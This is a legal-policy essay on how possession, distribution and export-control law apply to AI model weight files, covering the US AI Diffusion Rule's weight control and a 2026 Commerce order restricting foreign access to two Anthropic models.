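# What legally counts as possessing or distributing an AI model

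## What a model file contains and what possession and distribution mean

An AI model of the kind that governments now regulate is a very large set of numbers, together with instructions for calculating with them. A developer produces the numbers, called weights or parameters, through training, in which a computer processes large amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers until the calculation gives useful results. The finished weights are ordinary computer files that anyone who has them can copy, send, alter and run. Export controls, AI statutes, copyright, data protection and criminal law can all apply to these files, and in each field someone has to decide what is regulated and what a person must do with it to come under the rules. Much of the legal vocabulary predates AI; courts worked out what "possession" means, for example, in cases about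 drugs, guns and obscene pictures.

### What sits on disk

A downloaded model is usually a folder of files. The documentation for *quantize*, a tool in the free llama.cpp software for running models on ordinary computers, lists the folder's contents for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights. Four large files hold the weights, and an index records which file each weight is in. A configuration file gives the dimensions of the network, such as its number of layers. The tokenizer files determine how text is split into numbered fragments, the only form of text the model can process. The remaining files are a description, a licence and a use policy.

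The folder does not include the program that runs the model. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026) points out that the configuration file does not fully define the computation, and that the names attached to the blocks of numbers are only conventions until code interprets them. For well-known designs, that code is public. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a free library in which each model needs a configuration, the model code and a preprocessing component such as a tokenizer. A single command fetches the weights and loads everything. So a person with the folder needs only free software and a machine with enough memory. The weights are the part that is expensive to make and that nobody can reconstruct from a description.

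The boundary between a model and the surrounding product is less settled. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic and regulatory definitions and found that most blur the line between "model" and "system". It proposes that a model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture, meaning the exact specification of how the parameters turn an input into an output. An AI system is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects them. Under these definitions, the standing instructions a provider gives a chatbot, the setting that controls how random its answers are, and any database it consults are all outside the model. An input or output filter counts as part of the model only if it contains trained parameters of its own.

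The definition includes the architecture because weights alone cannot produce an answer. Read literally, though, it means that someone who carried only the weight files across a border would not be carrying a model, even though the code is free to download on the other side. A rule that names the weights themselves avoids this gap. Developers' own terms are not a reliable guide either. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" from GPT-4 onward, as its products came to include more than the model.

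### How large the file is

A weight file's size is roughly the number of weights times the bits used for each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. Seventy billion weights at 16 bits each, a common precision for published models, take 70 × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 gigabytes (GB). The same weights take 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits.

Real file sizes differ slightly from the formula. According to llama.cpp's figures, a 70-billion-weight Llama model takes up 280.9 GB at 32 bits per weight and 43.1 GB in a popular "4-bit" format. The smaller file uses nearly five bits per weight because the tool mixes precisions within one file by default. It fits on a cheap memory stick. The hardware listing *Llama 3.1 70B* gives 37.6 GB as the memory needed to run a 4-bit copy with room for a moderately long conversation. Two 24 GB consumer graphics cards have enough memory for this, as does an Apple M4 Max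 chip with 128 GB, which Apple has sold in laptops.

### The kinds of copy

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during or after training, and one training run can produce many. A fine-tuned model is an existing model that someone has trained further, usually with far less computation than the original training took. Fine-tuning changes the numbers in the file but leaves its size about the same. A quantized copy stores the same weights with fewer bits each, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when the two are loaded together and does nothing alone. Sun and colleagues count it as part of the model.

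Distillation trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The new model may behave much like the old one even if its maker never had the original weights. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users exchange text with it over the internet. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* treats control over weights and control over outputs as fundamentally different problems.

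Copies of a model are used to make further copies. Hugging Face, which runs the main download site for open models, hosts more than two million of them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees on the site and found eighteen direct descendants of one IBM language model, of which five were fine-tuned models and thirteen were quantized copies. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads go to models at least two derivations away from an original. The family trees rely on a label in model descriptions that names the parent model, so they omit derivatives uploaded without it. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses the same label to count derivatives.

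### Possession

In ordinary criminal law, possession requires control and knowledge. The Court of Appeal's *Cyprian Okoro (No 3) v R* (2018) sets out the English test for digital files. The defendant had illegal videos on his phone and said that other people had sent them to him over WhatsApp without his asking. The statutes did not define possession. The court held that the prosecution must show that the files were within his custody or control, so that he was capable of accessing them, and that he knew he had a file or group of files. The prosecution did not have to show that he knew what was in them. An earlier case about a bag of DVDs had taken the same approach. The holder had to know that the discs were there, and his ignorance of their contents was a matter for the statutory defences.

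American courts use similar elements with different labels. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, distinguishes actual possession, which is knowing and direct physical control of a thing at a given time, from constructive possession, which is knowing ownership, dominion or control over the thing or over the premises where it is. The Ninth Circuit's *6.15 Possession—Defined*, a standard jury instruction, combines both in one sentence. A person possesses something if they know of its presence and either physically control it or have the power and intention to control it. Several people can possess the same thing at once.

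These tests give some clear answers when applied to weights. An engineer with the files on a laptop has actual possession. A researcher who keeps them on a rented server abroad and holds the password has constructive possession. The company that owns the server physically controls the disk, but if it does not know what the customer stores there, the knowledge element is missing. Every employee of an AI company who can copy the weights at will arguably possesses them.

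The rule about contents is the harsher part of the English test. If a law banned possession of a particular model and used this test with no further defence, a person who knowingly kept a folder of weights would satisfy both elements even without knowing that the weights came from the banned model. Parliament softened the rule for images by allowing defences that the accused must prove, such as that they had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect what it was. Anyone drafting a law against "possession" of a model would have to decide whether to include similar defences.

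Courts also have to be clear about what the accused possessed. The UK's Criminal Cases Review Commission, which examines possible miscarriages of justice, reviewed a case in which the judge had told the jury to consider whether a man possessed some computer disks. The jury should have considered whether he possessed the image files on them, several of which had been deleted.

Possession and distribution are hard to apply to models because models can be copied. Someone who sends a model still has it, unlike a dealer who hands over a gun, and seizing one copy leaves the others in place. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a report on open-weight models, that publication comes with "no undo button" because anyone can keep copying and redistributing the weights indefinitely.

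Deletion causes the other difficulty. In *R v Porter*, a 2006 case that the Court of Appeal followed in *Okoro*, a man had deleted illegal images that remained on his hard drive. Specialist software could have recovered them, but he did not have it. The court held that he possessed the images only if he could retrieve them. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, therefore tells prosecutors to consider where on the device a deleted file is, how someone could retrieve it, and whether the suspect has the skill and software to do so. A commentator in Police Professional's *Indecent images deleted from computers* found it "obviously unsatisfactory" that the answer should depend on the suspect's know-how. An expert could hardly give up possession without getting rid of the computer.

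English prosecutors can still charge someone who downloaded an indecent image and then deleted it, because the law punishes "making" such an image as well as possessing one, and courts have read "making" to include downloading. A law on AI models could likewise punish acquiring or copying a model, and prosecutors would then depend much less on what remains on the disk. Such a law would not help an official check whether a company has obeyed an order to destroy its copies, because the company could wipe its server and still keep a copy on a memory stick.

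### The verbs that laws use instead

Many rules attach duties to an act rather than to possession. The verb a rule uses for that act matters because only some verbs require a file to change hands.

| Verb | What it requires, in plain words | Must someone receive the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Distribute | In the English law on indecent images: parting with the thing to another person, or exposing or offering it for others to acquire | No, an offer is enough |
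| Supply | Handing the thing over to someone for that person's own purposes | Yes, in the ordinary sense |
| Make available | Putting others in a position to obtain or use the thing, whether or not anyone does | No |
| Place on the market | In the EU's AI Act: making a model or system available in the Union for the first time, in the course of business, paid or free | No, access over the internet can count |
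| Deploy | In the AI Act, using a system under one's own authority, other than privately; in California's 2025 frontier AI statute, making a model available to others | No |
| Export | Sending or carrying the thing out of the country; US rules add some disclosures to foreigners at home | Usually something must cross a border or reach a foreign person |

Someone who sends a file and keeps the original has not literally parted with anything, but the second half of the English definition of "distribute" still covers them if they exposed the file or offered it to others, which includes posting it to a download site. "Deploy" needs more care than the other terms because its two senses apply to different people. Under the AI Act, a hospital that uses a bought-in diagnostic system is a deployer, whereas under the California statute, the developer deploys the model by letting others have it. "Place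 on the market" excludes a hobbyist who posts a model with no business purpose, and because it emphasizes the first occasion, a later re-upload of the same file may not count.

### Four tests for a legal object

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derived requirements for legal definitions from EU and US constitutional principles and from good drafting practice. A definition should cover all the cases that need regulation and no others. It should be precise, understandable, usable with the information people normally have, and able to remain so as technology changes. Sun and colleagues add that each element should correspond to something an official can observe or document. For model files, these requirements lead to four practical questions. Can an inspector recognise the object? How easily can someone change a file so that the definition no longer covers it? How many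 people hold it, and can the authorities reach them? How many of those holders are doing nothing wrong? The third question goes beyond Schuett's list because it concerns enforcement more than wording, but a definition of something as easy to copy as a file has little effect if the authorities cannot reach the people who hold it.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights, stores it at 16 bits per weight (140 GB in all) and posts the folder on Hugging Face. A stranger downloads the files, converts them into one, quantizes that to 4 bits and posts the result. Another user re-posts the smaller file, and someone else downloads it to a laptop. These steps are ordinary. Arm, the chip designer, publishes a tutorial on downloading, converting, quantizing and running a 70-billion-weight Llama model. *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct GGUF*, a page by CHangCS, offers a Meta model that a different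 user, bartowski, had quantized.

An inspector can easily recognise the model files at the developer's premises. Their names and sizes are known, and an exact copy can be confirmed by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. British police already identify known abuse images by comparing the hashes of files on a seized device with a national database. This method fails on the laptop because the file there is less than a third of its original size and its bytes are different, so its hash doesn't match any the developer published.

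Quantizing a model with llama.cpp takes two commands, one to convert the files and one to quantize the result. The llama.cpp documentation gives figures for 23 quantized formats of a single model, from about 8.5 to 2 bits per weight, and each format produces a different file. The same tool can remove layers and overwrite the descriptive labels inside the file. Someone could therefore evade a definition based on a hash, file size or name within minutes. A definition that covers anything derived from the original is much harder to evade, but it requires the inspector to prove where the file came from, which may be difficult if its holder has stripped the labels.

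The number of holders changes most when a model is published. Before publication, only the developer has the files, perhaps along with a cloud company that stores them, and a regulator can write to both. Afterwards, a regulator can still write to the download site's legal department, but people in any number of countries also have the files, and some have passed them on by other routes. The use policy in the folder stays with the files only until someone deletes it, and it may not bind anyone in practice. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

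Most people at the end of this chain are probably students, programmers, researchers and small firms who downloaded a file legally and for free. A ban on possessing the model "or any derivative" would cover a 4-bit copy on a laptop, which a ban that identified the model by its file hash would miss. It would also cover everyone who had fine-tuned the model for a harmless purpose, and would make them offenders on the day it took effect unless it included an exemption or allowed time for deletion.

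## The US export rule that named model weights

From January 2025 to November 2026, the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) listed the weights of the largest unpublished AI models as a controlled item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the EAR, added the entry through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the entry and has now removed it. The text is still worth studying because its drafters had to decide which numbers count as weights, how large a model must be to be controlled, how to treat altered copies, and what happens when a developer publishes a model.

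### How the regulations control an item

BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology whose export may need its permission, and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The number for weights was 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, meaning roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use something. BIS described AI models as "software programs" but classed their weights as technology rather than software, which has the letter D. This mattered because, under the EAR, revealing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), but giving them ready-to-run software does not.

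An entry also gives the reasons for control, which together with the destination determine whether an exporter needs a licence. The main reason for 4E091 was "regional stability", which applied to every country. An exporter who needs a licence can apply for one or rely on a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of approval, it grants them unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, it expects to refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

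For weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a presumption of denial to any recipient if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the United States and 18 other listed places, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland were not on the list. BIS justified this partly on the grounds that a terrorist group that obtained the weights through even one diversion might have the model's full capabilities permanently. It added that weights are so easy to copy that a single leak would be hard to contain.

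Companies based in the 19 places could use a licence exception instead. It let them keep weights almost anywhere except Macau and the countries in the EAR's Group D:5, which includes China. The rule, as copied unofficially in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025), required them to store the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through every connection. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface. Extracting a model with a trillion 16-bit weights (2,000 GB) in six months would take about 127 kilobytes a second, which is much slower than ordinary home broadband.

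BIS did not require a licence for deemed exports to permanent employees of companies based in the 19 places. A Californian developer could therefore let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights, but would have needed a licence to show them to a visiting researcher employed by a Chinese university.

### What 4E091 covered

The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, and a technical note defined parameters as "any value learned during training". Because the entry controlled the parameters themselves, it covered weight files exported without any code. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose to control weights because rivals can often read about the rest of a model's design or work it out, and because direct access to weights makes it easier to remove a developer's safeguards.

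The technical notes explained how to count operations. When a simple network processes a piece of data, each weight takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weight takes four more. Training a model with N weights on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. For a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are fragments of text. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly one-sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold. A model trained on the same number of tokens would need about 1.1 trillion weights to reach the threshold.

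An inspector can count the weights in a file, but calculating the computation used in training also requires the amount of training data, which the file does not normally record. Evidence of that amount is in the developer's records and its cloud provider's bills. BIS called computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said that it would consider better measures. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below that threshold were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would not have worked.

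Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and curating data did not. BIS also anticipated that a developer might use a large secret model to generate training data for another model. If more than ten percent of the new model's training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If the older model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a model with unpublished weights took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and a second model took 2 × 10^25, with 15 percent of them spent on unpublished data from the first. The second model would be well under the threshold by itself, but the combined total of 1.1 × 10^26 would make it subject to the export controls.

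Another note excluded from 4E091 any model trained with fewer operations than someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model on a range of common benchmarks. This threshold moved with the best published model but was not supposed to fall as methods improved. A developer could classify its own model with the help of official guidance or ask BIS to do it.

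BIS summarised this as an exemption for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". However, the note set the limit by training operations rather than power. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations by public methods, a developer with better private methods could train a stronger model on 2 × 10^26 and export its weights freely. The gap was more than theoretical, since BIS itself observed that private advances let closed developers get more capability from the same computation.

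Anyone could raise the rule's floor by publishing a model's weights. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and that independent measures placed the model within one generation of the US frontier. If BIS had been applying the rule, Moonshot's decision might have released some American companies' secret weights from US control. BIS could reasonably defend the principle on the grounds that nobody has much reason to steal a weaker model when a stronger one is free.

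The entry also exempted models made by further training published weights, if the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. BIS's introduction to the rule gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25. The reference amount is unclear because the rule cited "Note 2", and both the technical notes and the ordinary notes had a second item. If the percentage referred to the original model's training, the exemption made no difference to a published model trained with less than 7.5 × 10^25 operations, because the permitted extra training could not bring its total to 10^26 operations.

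### Models trained abroad and cloud customers

American export law can apply to some goods made in other countries with American technology, under what are called foreign direct product rules. BIS wrote one for model weights. If the chips or servers used for training were subject to the EAR and on a specified part of the control list, the weights were subject to the EAR too, regardless of who had trained them. A French company that used Nvidia's most advanced chips in Paris to train a model above the threshold would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Brazilian company.

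Under a note to this provision in AGORA's copy, foreign-made weights stayed within the rule after "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques", and BIS explained that this held even if the extra work was done on uncontrolled hardware. The 4E091 entry mentioned fine-tuning but not quantization. US jurisdiction would have been harder to prove, because it depended on which chips were used for training, and a weight file carries no reliable trace of them. A company could have claimed that it used only hardware outside the EAR, and BIS would have needed purchase records or informants to show otherwise.

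A cloud provider that rents out computers to train a model lets the customer have the finished weights, and if both companies are in the United States, nothing crosses a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with this situation through a "red flag", its term for circumstances that should prompt an exporter to ask questions. If a provider helped train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer that was headquartered outside the 19 places, or whose ultimate parent was, it was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that did nothing risked liability for aiding and abetting an illegal export.

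Providers are better placed than customs officers to notice a very large training run, since they know how many chips a customer rents and for how long. But a customer could split the work among several providers, and the guidance relied on the customer to answer honestly about what it would do next. BIS set stricter rules for foreign data centres that sought its standing approval to import advanced chips. They needed permission to train a model covered by 4E091 for companies based outside the 19 places, but not to fine-tune one within a 25 percent limit or to run models for customers.

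### The exclusion for published weights

The EAR do not apply to most technology and software that is already public. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the government's online code of regulations, defines published items as unclassified ones "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". SLAC's *Publicly Available*, guidance from a US national laboratory, lists posting on a public internet site as one way to do this. A note in the 4E091 entry repeated this exclusion.

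The table shows the effect on a single file, assuming that an American developer has trained a secret model with 2 × 10^26 operations and that the moving floor is still below that figure.

| What the developer does with the weights | Position under the AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|
| Sends them to a Chinese company | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Sends them to a Swiss company | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
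| Sends them to a Japanese company in Tokyo | Licence exception available if storage meets the security conditions |
| Keeps them and sells access over the internet | No new restriction |
| Posts them for anyone to download | No licence needed, and the EAR stop applying to them |

The Chinese and Swiss companies can both have the file in the end, provided that everyone else can have it too.

What counts as "published" is less clear than the table suggests. Many open-weight models come with a licence, and if its terms limited who could receive further copies, the weights might not count as available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". By contrast, if a thief posted stolen weights, that might end the control for everybody, because the definition depends on whether an item has been made available and doesn't expressly require the owner's consent. BIS used narrower wording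 in its conditions for approved data centres, which exempted only "intentional publication".

The usual defence of the exclusion, that control is futile after publication, is largely right about later copies but does not explain why the first upload should be exempt. If an adversary can download the file anonymously, a licence requirement for the next person who emails it would burden only people who obey the law. At the first upload, however, the developer still has the only copies, so a licence requirement could have an effect.

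BIS gave a different reason for not restricting the publication of model weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models, including for safety research and small companies, "currently outweigh" the risks. That judgment could change as open models improved, and BIS said it would keep monitoring them.

The objection to the exclusion is that it rewards the widest possible disclosure. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that it limited the new control to a narrow class of models and left out most open-source development. This is a fair description of the rule's scope, but the exclusion's effect on behaviour is probably smaller. Developers with the strongest models usually earn money by keeping the weights secret and would not give them away to avoid applying for a licence. The exclusion matters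 more to developers that already lean towards releasing weights, and to foreign developers whose business model depends on it.

Extending export controls to the publication of model weights would have drawbacks. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy open access without doing much to reduce foreign risks. Another Just Security article, from August 2026, argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. This second argument is persuasive while Chinese companies publish models close to the frontier, but it is much weaker for a model well ahead of anything already public.

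The exclusion is also a policy choice, and the government has sometimes chosen differently. An older version of the EAR, reproduced by Casemine, authorised exports of publicly available encryption source code, subject to notification, but still treated the code as "subject to the EAR". BIS says it treats encryption software specially because it controls the software for what it does, not for the information it contains. Computer files for printing firearm parts are another exception to the exclusion. Weights resemble both, since people value them mainly for what they do when a computer runs them. BIS could have drafted a similar exception for weights, though free-speech law might have limited its scope.

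### Rescission and what remains

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The announcement did not repeal the rule, so the licence requirement stayed on the books for another eighteen months. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended it on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that BIS had never enforced it. There is therefore no record of how officials would have handled a contested operation count, a ruling on the moving floor or a prosecution over foreign-made weights.

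With 4E091 gone, no ECCN names the weights of general-purpose models. Unpublished weights can still be subject to the EAR, normally as EAR99, the category for items that no specific entry covers. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, but not freely to embargoed destinations, blacklisted recipients or prohibited uses such as weapons of mass destruction. A developer can therefore email unpublished frontier weights to an ordinary company in Switzerland without a licence, unless the government has told it that its models need one. A June 2026 directive to Anthropic placed two of its models under control, according to NCUSCR's event page *Open or Closed*, which also notes that the controls were later removed.

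Many other entries cover software or technology for a particular controlled item, so a model built specifically to design such an item might fall under one of them. A general-purpose model that can help with the design fits that wording badly. Just Security points out that the EAR's definition of technology covers the information needed to make or use a controlled item, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A model's answer could therefore be controlled technology even when its weights are not. This would do little to control someone who downloads published weights and asks the question on their own computer, because no exporter handles the answer.

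Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware is an obvious candidate because a published model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 GB even at 4 bits per weight, and serving it to many users requires many advanced chips. BIS's November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips destined for data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies. Chip controls do much less to limit the use of a 70-billion-weight model that runs on a laptop.

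Regulators may also be able to control skilled help. The EAR restrict some support that Americans give to foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services, even when the items involved are not subject to the regulations. An American engineer who adapted a published model for such a customer could break those rules even though anyone may download the weights. Prosecutors would have to prove what the engineer did and for whom, but not that the file was a controlled item.

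## Whether using a hosted model counts as receiving it

The AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict the use of hosted models, because BIS regulated the weights, which customers of a hosted model never receive. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. It withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court had decided whether using a model over the internet is an export.

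### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic, an AI company based in San Francisco, released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable was a public version of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic meant only for government bodies and selected companies. The public version had safeguards against use for cybersecurity tasks. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

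*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, describes a letter that Bloomberg obtained. The letter required Anthropic to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included deemed exports, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the EAR, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any organisation incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered a programmer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's engineers on work visas.

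Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that messaged Fable once a minute. The first failure came at 9:59 pm Eastern, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic said in a statement that officials believed someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the technique it had reviewed essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

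On 26 June, Lutnick's second letter allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It exempted those institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement, but did not mention Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that an item reaches someone the government wants to keep it from. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

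The second letter suggests that the department thought using a model on Anthropic's servers counted as an export. The operative sentence of the first letter, dated 12 June, does not mention use or access, and on its words alone it might have covered only people who received the weights. But on 26 June Lutnick wrote of permitting partners "to access" Mythos 5, and an exemption for the foreign staff of American customers would have had little purpose if such use did not count as an export.

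### The powers that Commerce cited

The June order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

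Lutnick cited two powers. One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. It lets the department set interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had first gone through the interagency review and public notice that the next paragraph of the statute requires. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. He explained that "is informed" letters need not follow the process for licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). His explanation doesn't settle whether section 4817 required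 a separate process.

The other power was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows BIS to require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a "military-intelligence" use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that Mythos's reported hacking ability gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But the law firm found no precedent for using the section to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

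Both provisions give the department power over exports, but neither establishes that access to a model is an export. This is the main gap that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds in the order.

### What reaches the user

The EAR cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which pass an item on within a foreign country. When the Toronto programmer used Fable, the weights stayed on the provider's servers, while text crossed the border in both directions.

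The Boston student's prompts need not leave the country, so the government would have to rely on the deemed-export rule, which requires a release that reveals technology or source code. A Harvard Law Review essay points out that a user of Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The same essay quotes a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release either, because it does not reveal the technology. An employee who has the password to a folder of weights but has never opened it has potential access, and the student has less access than that employee.

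A reply from a hosted model contains far less data than the model itself. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 GB, while a thousand-word reply is about six kilobytes of text. Even if every byte of a reply carried one byte of the weights, which it does not, a user would need more than 300 million such replies to collect the whole file.

The EAR's treatment of ordinary programs also weakens the government's position. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If BIS does not find a release when a foreigner has the entire program and might laboriously reconstruct its source code, it is hard to see why it should find one when a foreigner has only a model's answers.

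People cannot read weights any more than they can read object code, so the comparison could extend to the weights themselves, which the department would not want. If BIS classed weights as software in object-code form, Anthropic could give the files to a foreign engineer in California without making a deemed export. BIS had avoided this problem in ECCN 4E091 by classing weights as technology, but Lutnick's letter did not rely on that entry.

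### What BIS had told cloud companies

BIS had already considered remote use in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering companies' questions. BIS (2009) told one inquirer that renting out computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If a foreign customer then exported the data it had produced, the provider was not the exporter. The provider also did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. Anthropic's situation differs because it supplies the model and computes every answer, whereas that provider could not see which application a customer was running.

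BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addresses a case closer to hosted models, in which foreign customers used programs on American servers without downloading them. BIS concluded that "there is no export of software" in this arrangement, so it needed no licence even if the program was a restricted encryption product and the user was a foreign government. An export lawyer objected in Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* that someone who uses Photoshop on a distant server uses it exactly as if it were on their own hard drive.

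That objection has some force for AI, since a spy who can query a hosted model gets much of what makes it useful. But someone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards, use the model unobserved, and keep using it after the developer closes their account. The law therefore has reason to treat holding the weights differently from using a hosted model.

BIS cautioned in the 2014 opinion that "there may be export of technology in this context", even though no software had moved. A hosted engineering program that showed a controlled design to a foreign customer would presumably export technology, and a chatbot that wrote such a design for that customer might too.

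Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on the opinions, which remain on the BIS website. Nixon Peabody (2011) warned that the two earlier ones "only address a limited range of scenarios", and BIS itself told the 2009 inquirer that different facts could bring different obligations. The opinions therefore don't prevent BIS from changing its position on AI. A court would probably expect BIS to give reasons for the change, but Lutnick gave none in his letter.

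The 2009 opinion also describes a narrower way to control hosted services. Section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts American support for foreign weapons programmes, can apply to a provider that knows its service will directly assist one. BIS could use this section against a company that knew a customer was designing a missile with its chatbot, and would not have to show that the company had exported the model.

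### The case for the government's reading

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the general case for the order, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern dual-use capabilities such as advanced AI models, which have both civilian and military applications. Connecting that purpose to the words "export" and "release" is harder, and the government could try several ways of doing it.

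The government could point to distillation. Anthropic itself has frequently warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities by querying them systematically. The government might then argue that access amounts to release if enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that this is again only potential access. Distillation also takes a massive number of queries, so it might justify limits on bulk use or a licence for suspicious customers, but hardly a rule against the student in Boston asking for help with an essay.

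A better argument is that some of the model's outputs are themselves controlled technology. For Fable and Mythos, Rozenshtein suggests, these might be outputs that help an adversary carry out cyberattacks. The user plainly receives the output, so showing a release is no longer a problem. This argument also fits the reservation in the 2014 opinion.

Lutnick's letter controlled two models but identified no outputs. Mayer Brown observes that it did not say which controlled items the models were necessary for. Most of what a general-purpose chatbot writes has nothing to do with any controlled item. To justify banning all foreign use because of the models' outputs, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so nothing less would prevent illegal exports. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters were too weak.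 Even if they were, answers that nobody has yet asked for are at most potential technology.

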